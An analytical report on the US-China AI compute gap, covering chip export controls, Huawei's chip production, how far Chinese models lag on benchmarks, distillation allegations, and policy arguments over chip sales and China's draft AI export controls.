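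Export controls explain only part of the gap. American companies have also spent much more on data centres, and they would have some of their lead even if China could buy any chips it wanted. But Chinese companies expressed interest in millions of H200s, and they rent chips abroad and buy smuggled ones, often at some legal risk. They clearly want more computing power than they can lawfully get, so the controls must account for a good part of the gap.

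### A large Chinese site, seen from above

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate the computing power of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. The type, size and number of cooling units on a building show roughly how much heat it can remove, and therefore how much electricity its computers can use. Four buildings had dense cooling, enough for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. The estimate excludes the campus's northern zone, where similar buildings had very few cooling towers.

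They then looked for signs of activity. One image showed what seemed to be water vapour above a cooling tower, and another had coloured ghost images around the fans, which suggests they were turning. Three of the four buildings appeared to be running.

Cottier and Bye estimated the number of chips at Horinger from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that a chip goes into service four months after its sale. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. A 910C has about 76% of the performance of an Nvidia H100, and the total came to 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is roughly 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world.

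The 90% range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Only two of the other Chinese sites the researchers reviewed in depth were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

The gap will probably widen. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that computing capacity at Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, about 1.7 times the August 2026 level. If the world's AI computing capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, it will grow about sixfold over the same 18 months.

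The Horinger campus is still big enough to train a large model. At 40% of top speed, its chips could perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in most American laws that set one, in about 36 days. Huawei's software may not let the chips reach 40%, and the campus probably serves many customers. A shortage of computing on this scale allows a large training run, but it leaves less for the experiments beforehand and for serving users afterwards.

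### Huawei's chips

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful, so Huawei's output would equal about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's about 23 million. Huawei would therefore produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, and no more than 6% even at the extremes of the estimates.

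Memory is the main limit. Epoch AI worked out Huawei's production by asking how many chips each source of memory could support:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Probable source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, cheaper memory made in China |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung memory, and memory smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | High-bandwidth memory made in China |
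| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

About a third of Huawei's AI chips depend on foreign memory that the company stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China's entire domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

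Huawei's new Ascend 950 performs about 10^15 8-bit operations a second, roughly half as many as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. By this measure it is also weaker than its predecessor, the 910C, although it can do faster 4-bit arithmetic. The 950 is probably weaker because many of the 910C's processors came from TSMC, while the 950 relies much more on the Chinese fab SMIC. Huawei chose smaller processors for the 950 because large ones are more likely to contain a defect. Huawei had to shrink its processors because it lost its best supplier, which is fairly direct evidence that the controls work.

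Huawei compares better on other measures. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 does 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar, which matters for inference. Huawei also links 384 chips in one fast system, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72.

Chinese developers already use Huawei's chips to run models. In April 2026 DeepSeek released V4, and Huawei said its whole Ascend product line could run it. In December DeepSeek said Ascend 950 chips handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. DeepSeek did not define "substantial", but its statement concerns a service with real users, which is better evidence than a demonstration.

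There is less evidence about training on Chinese chips. According to Baptista, Huawei told reporters that its chips were used for an unspecified part of V4-Flash's training. Tom's Hardware reported that a Huawei-led team later used at least 1,000 of the company's 910C chips for post-training (the stage after a model's main training run) on DeepSeek models of up to 1.6 trillion parameters. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examined whether that was technically plausible. In April, the South China Morning Post still described the most advanced Chinese models as reliant on American chips for training. Epoch AI says one reason is that the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. It expects developers to prefer Western chips for some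 years when they can get them.

### How far Chinese models trail

Researchers usually measure how far Chinese models trail American ones by testing a Chinese model, finding the American model with a similar score, and counting the months between the two releases. Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many benchmarks. CAISI (2026) used its own set of tests for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models on 70 narrow cyber tasks.

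| Measure | Models | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index, since 2023 | Best Chinese models | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI's tests, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| UK AISI's cyber tasks, most of 2025 | Open-weight models | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AISI's cyber tasks, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), by contrast, concluded that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had "closed almost completely", and Caixin Global (2026) put the remaining gap at 2.7%. This result does not necessarily contradict the others, because a small percentage gap can still represent many months of work if top models' scores are close together.

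How Kimi K3, released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in July 2026, compares with American models depends heavily on the test. On its release, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models in a comparison of front-end coding, which produces the part of a website that users see. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind in hacking. On 41 real flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, the ability to run any program on the victim's machine. The best American models achieved it on 20 of the 41 on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the American models reached step 28.5.

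These tests are closer to what national security officials worry about than a ranking of web pages is. But the sample is small, and Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts.

In the newest comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro still trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points in early December on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). On another index, it matched a level that a closed American model had reached only 93 days earlier. All these figures compare released models and exclude any that laboratories have kept private.

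### Why months and not years?

A rough calculation suggests what delay to expect from a shortage of computing alone. Training compute for notable models was growing about fourfold a year, and better algorithms were making each operation worth about 2.8 times as much. If both rates still hold, the effective size of a leading training run grows about elevenfold a year, and

delay in months = 12 × log(compute shortage) ÷ log(11).

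A country whose largest runs used a tenth as much compute would be almost a year behind, and one whose runs used a quarter as much would be seven months behind. Chinese models therefore trail by somewhat less than a tenfold gap in national computing would suggest. The formula assumes, however, that both countries know the same methods and devote the same share of their chips to their best models.

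Several things could have kept the delay short. Chinese developers had stockpiled chips before the controls tightened, and smuggled chips may make up about a third of China's AI computing. DeepSeek and others have designed models that need less computing and memory. These designs might have appeared anyway, but scarcity gave Chinese engineers more reason to look for them.

Renting computing power abroad seems particularly important for some companies. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 months or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each release were still as far behind American models on its first day as releases are now, doubling the interval would add three months to the average delay and six to the longest.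 That would exceed most of the year-to-year changes researchers have measured.

Moonshot wants access restored, so it has reason to make the loss it forecasts sound serious. Actual delays are harder to attribute. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributed the late arrival of GLM-5.5, from the Chinese company Z.AI, to the November rule on overseas data centres and to new blocks by OpenAI and Anthropic on copying their models' outputs. The rule had been in force for a week, and existing operators have until February to obtain licences, so the blocks, or data-centre owners acting early, are more plausible explanations for delays that had already happened.

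### Distillation as a way round scarcity

Chinese developers can also learn directly from stronger American models through distillation, which saves them some of the computing and trial and error that went into those models.

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distillation on an "industrial scale". The agencies listed the models each company had targeted and how it disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. CyberScoop reported that the agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement".

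The public details fit a more limited role. Caixin Global (2026) reports that in February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the text DeepSeek used to train V3. That is far too little to train a model from scratch but a lot for the final stages of training, when a developer teaches a model to reason, write code and use tools.

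The dates for Kimi K3 suggest the same. US agencies allege that Moonshot trained it on data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which came out in June. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, so it had at most about six weeks to use that data and must have done most of the basic training before Fable 5 came out. Distillation could still explain much of how good the model seemed to users.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents for AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) and found increasingly sophisticated distillation methods. An unnamed US official said Washington regarded distillation as the main reason the gap between US and Chinese AI had narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

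China's government dismissed the September advisory the next day, ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reported, and its officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. The commerce ministry also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). Distillation is common, and Chinese open-weight models are easy to distill because anyone can run them. The American complaint is mainly about false accounts and broken terms of service.

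Michael Kratsios, the President's science and technology adviser, argued in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) that the abilities of distilled models might not hold up as detection improves. If he is right, the next year should show it. If the delay grows after OpenAI and Anthropic tighten access, distillation had done much to keep it short, although the November cloud rule will make it hard to separate the effect of tighter access from that of the rule.

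### What the armed forces can do with a few chips

Distillation matters most for the military aim. Researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army use it widely, according to a Reuters review of documents, some of them compiled by the Jamestown Foundation, a research group in Washington. Distillation appeals to them because it can produce a small, specialised model that an institute can run locally without a huge cluster, according to MyJoyOnline, which carried the report.

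A national shortage of chips does little to prevent this. If the army had priority access to even 1% of China's computing power, it would have about 28,000 H100-equivalents by ChinaTalk's estimate, enough to run hundreds of copies of a large model. The controls may still limit very large military projects, such as analysing all of a country's satellite images every day. But the documents show what researchers write about, and little about what the armed forces have put into service.

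### The case for tight controls

Supporters of tight controls care more about how many copies of a model each country can run than about how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. AI agents work on a task for hours and may call a model thousands of times, which takes a lot of computing power. If the United States has seven times as much computing power as China, it can run about seven times as many agents of equal quality in offices, laboratories and cyber operations. Some of those agents can do AI research, which would turn an advantage in chips into better models. On this view, Kimi K3's good test scores matter little if Moonshot cannot serve the model to many people.

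Chinese developers show signs of such a shortage. DeepSeek warned that V4 would have limited capacity until Huawei delivered more chips in the second half of 2026. Chinese developers raised prices and withdrew unlimited subscriptions, according to Fortune (2026), but so did American companies, which have far more chips. DeepSeek charged only $3.48 per million output tokens for V4-Pro, compared with $25 to $30 at Anthropic and OpenAI. That low price reflects an efficient model or thin margins, and does not indicate how many customers the company could serve.

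The case against loosening the controls rests on Huawei's small output. The Council on Foreign Relations warned that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so three million would equal more than three years of Huawei's production at the 2026 rate. Even the nearly 900,000 allowed under the January rule would match Huawei's entire 2026 output, by Epoch AI's count. The council also claimed that a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would not bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. That is hard to reconcile with the same figures, because a hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be almost four times Nvidia's.

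### The case for selling

Jensen Huang of Nvidia and David Sacks, the former White House adviser, argue that a ban on chip sales to China helps Huawei by forcing China's best engineers to write software for its platform. Most AI software runs on Nvidia's platform, and companies that build on it find it expensive to switch. Under a ban, the engineers would fix the faults in Huawei's platform, train students on it and publish code that others can use. Within a few years, Huawei would have a platform it could never have built alone. It could then sell complete systems in Asia, Africa and the Gulf, with free Chinese models already adapted to them. On this view, the United States would have given up revenue and influence to delay China for a short time.

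DeepSeek's conduct supports this argument. It gave Huawei early access to V4 and withheld the model from American chipmakers, although it had previously worked closely with Nvidia. It has also published the code it uses to run models on Ascend chips, so other companies can now copy its work.

The weakness of the argument is that Huawei's sales are limited by its supply of memory rather than by demand. If Huawei can already sell everything it makes, Nvidia's sales to China add to the country's computing power without taking much business from Huawei. This could change around 2028, when Epoch AI expects Chinese memory production to have grown and the quality of Huawei's processors to become the bigger constraint. Chinese buyers might then have a choice between the two companies, and sales of American chips could take revenue that Huawei would otherwise spend on research.

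### What happened when sales were allowed

Nvidia sold large numbers of H20s in China before April 2025, but Huawei and the Chinese government did not stop building a substitute for American chips. Huawei stockpiled TSMC processors and foreign memory in 2024 and 2025, and released the 910C.

In July 2025, Washington agreed to license H20 sales to China again. According to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, Nvidia sold none there in the quarter that ended that month, mostly because the licences came too late. Sales stayed very low in the following quarter because Beijing discouraged purchases, and even the much better H200 later met similar resistance.

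Chinese companies evidently would become dependent on Nvidia if they could, but their government is determined not to let them, which seriously weakens the argument that sales create leverage. Huang and Sacks could reply that Beijing became so determined because of the earlier bans, and that a steady supply from the start might have worked. That can't be tested, but China had named semiconductors as a national priority well before 2022.

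The same events also went against the supporters' fears. H200s had not reached China in large numbers by late February 2026, partly because of China's own policy. A permissive rule does less harm than its critics expect if the buyer's government restricts purchases, but Beijing could relax its restrictions whenever it needed chips badly enough. The November measures cut off rented computing, so Beijing may reach that point sooner.

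### Costs for Americans and allies

Nvidia's H20 sales fell by $4 billion in the quarter after the April 2025 restriction, equal to about 12% of its $33.8 billion in data-centre computing revenue that quarter. That revenue was still 50% higher than a year earlier, and the lost sales have not left Nvidia short of money for research. The potential loss is larger, since a full allowance of 900,000 H200s at $30,000 each would bring in $27 billion.

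Allied companies lose business as well. Samsung and SK Hynix, whose memory was used in Huawei's 910C, lost that market under the December 2024 controls, and ASML would lose more business under the MATCH Act. Allied governments are reluctant to restrict sales partly because they bear costs for a policy that Washington changes at short notice. The US request that the Dutch restrict older machines is harder to defend in The Hague when the United States approves the H200 for China in the same period.

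Meanwhile, American companies use Chinese developers' open-weight models, which are cheap, work well and are easy to adapt. A report by the Republican chairs of two House committees, published on 20 November 2026, named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The chairs recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

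Chip controls may have encouraged Chinese developers to publish their models' weights, because a developer that does so does not need chips to serve every user. Export controls on chips cannot stop a company in San Francisco from running Moonshot's Kimi K3 on American hardware. Moonshot gains reputation and improvements made by others while using little of its own computing power.

Washington could restrict the developers instead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that sanctions were "on the table" for companies that engage in covert distillation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that the administration had considered putting Chinese laboratories on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would effectively cut off American access without a licence. The article also described the White House as wanting to preserve open AI development. Restricting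 Chinese laboratories would conflict with that goal, since many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

### China's draft controls of October 2026

China is preparing its own restrictions. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model on computers abroad. The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one purpose of the controls was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* explains that exporters of the 23 technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect.

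The draft would not cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface. American rules treated rented chips in much the same way until November. The draft would also exempt technology that is already public, so American companies could presumably keep using the Chinese models they have downloaded. Future open-source releases would go through simplified licensing, which would let Beijing hold back a model it considered too valuable to share.
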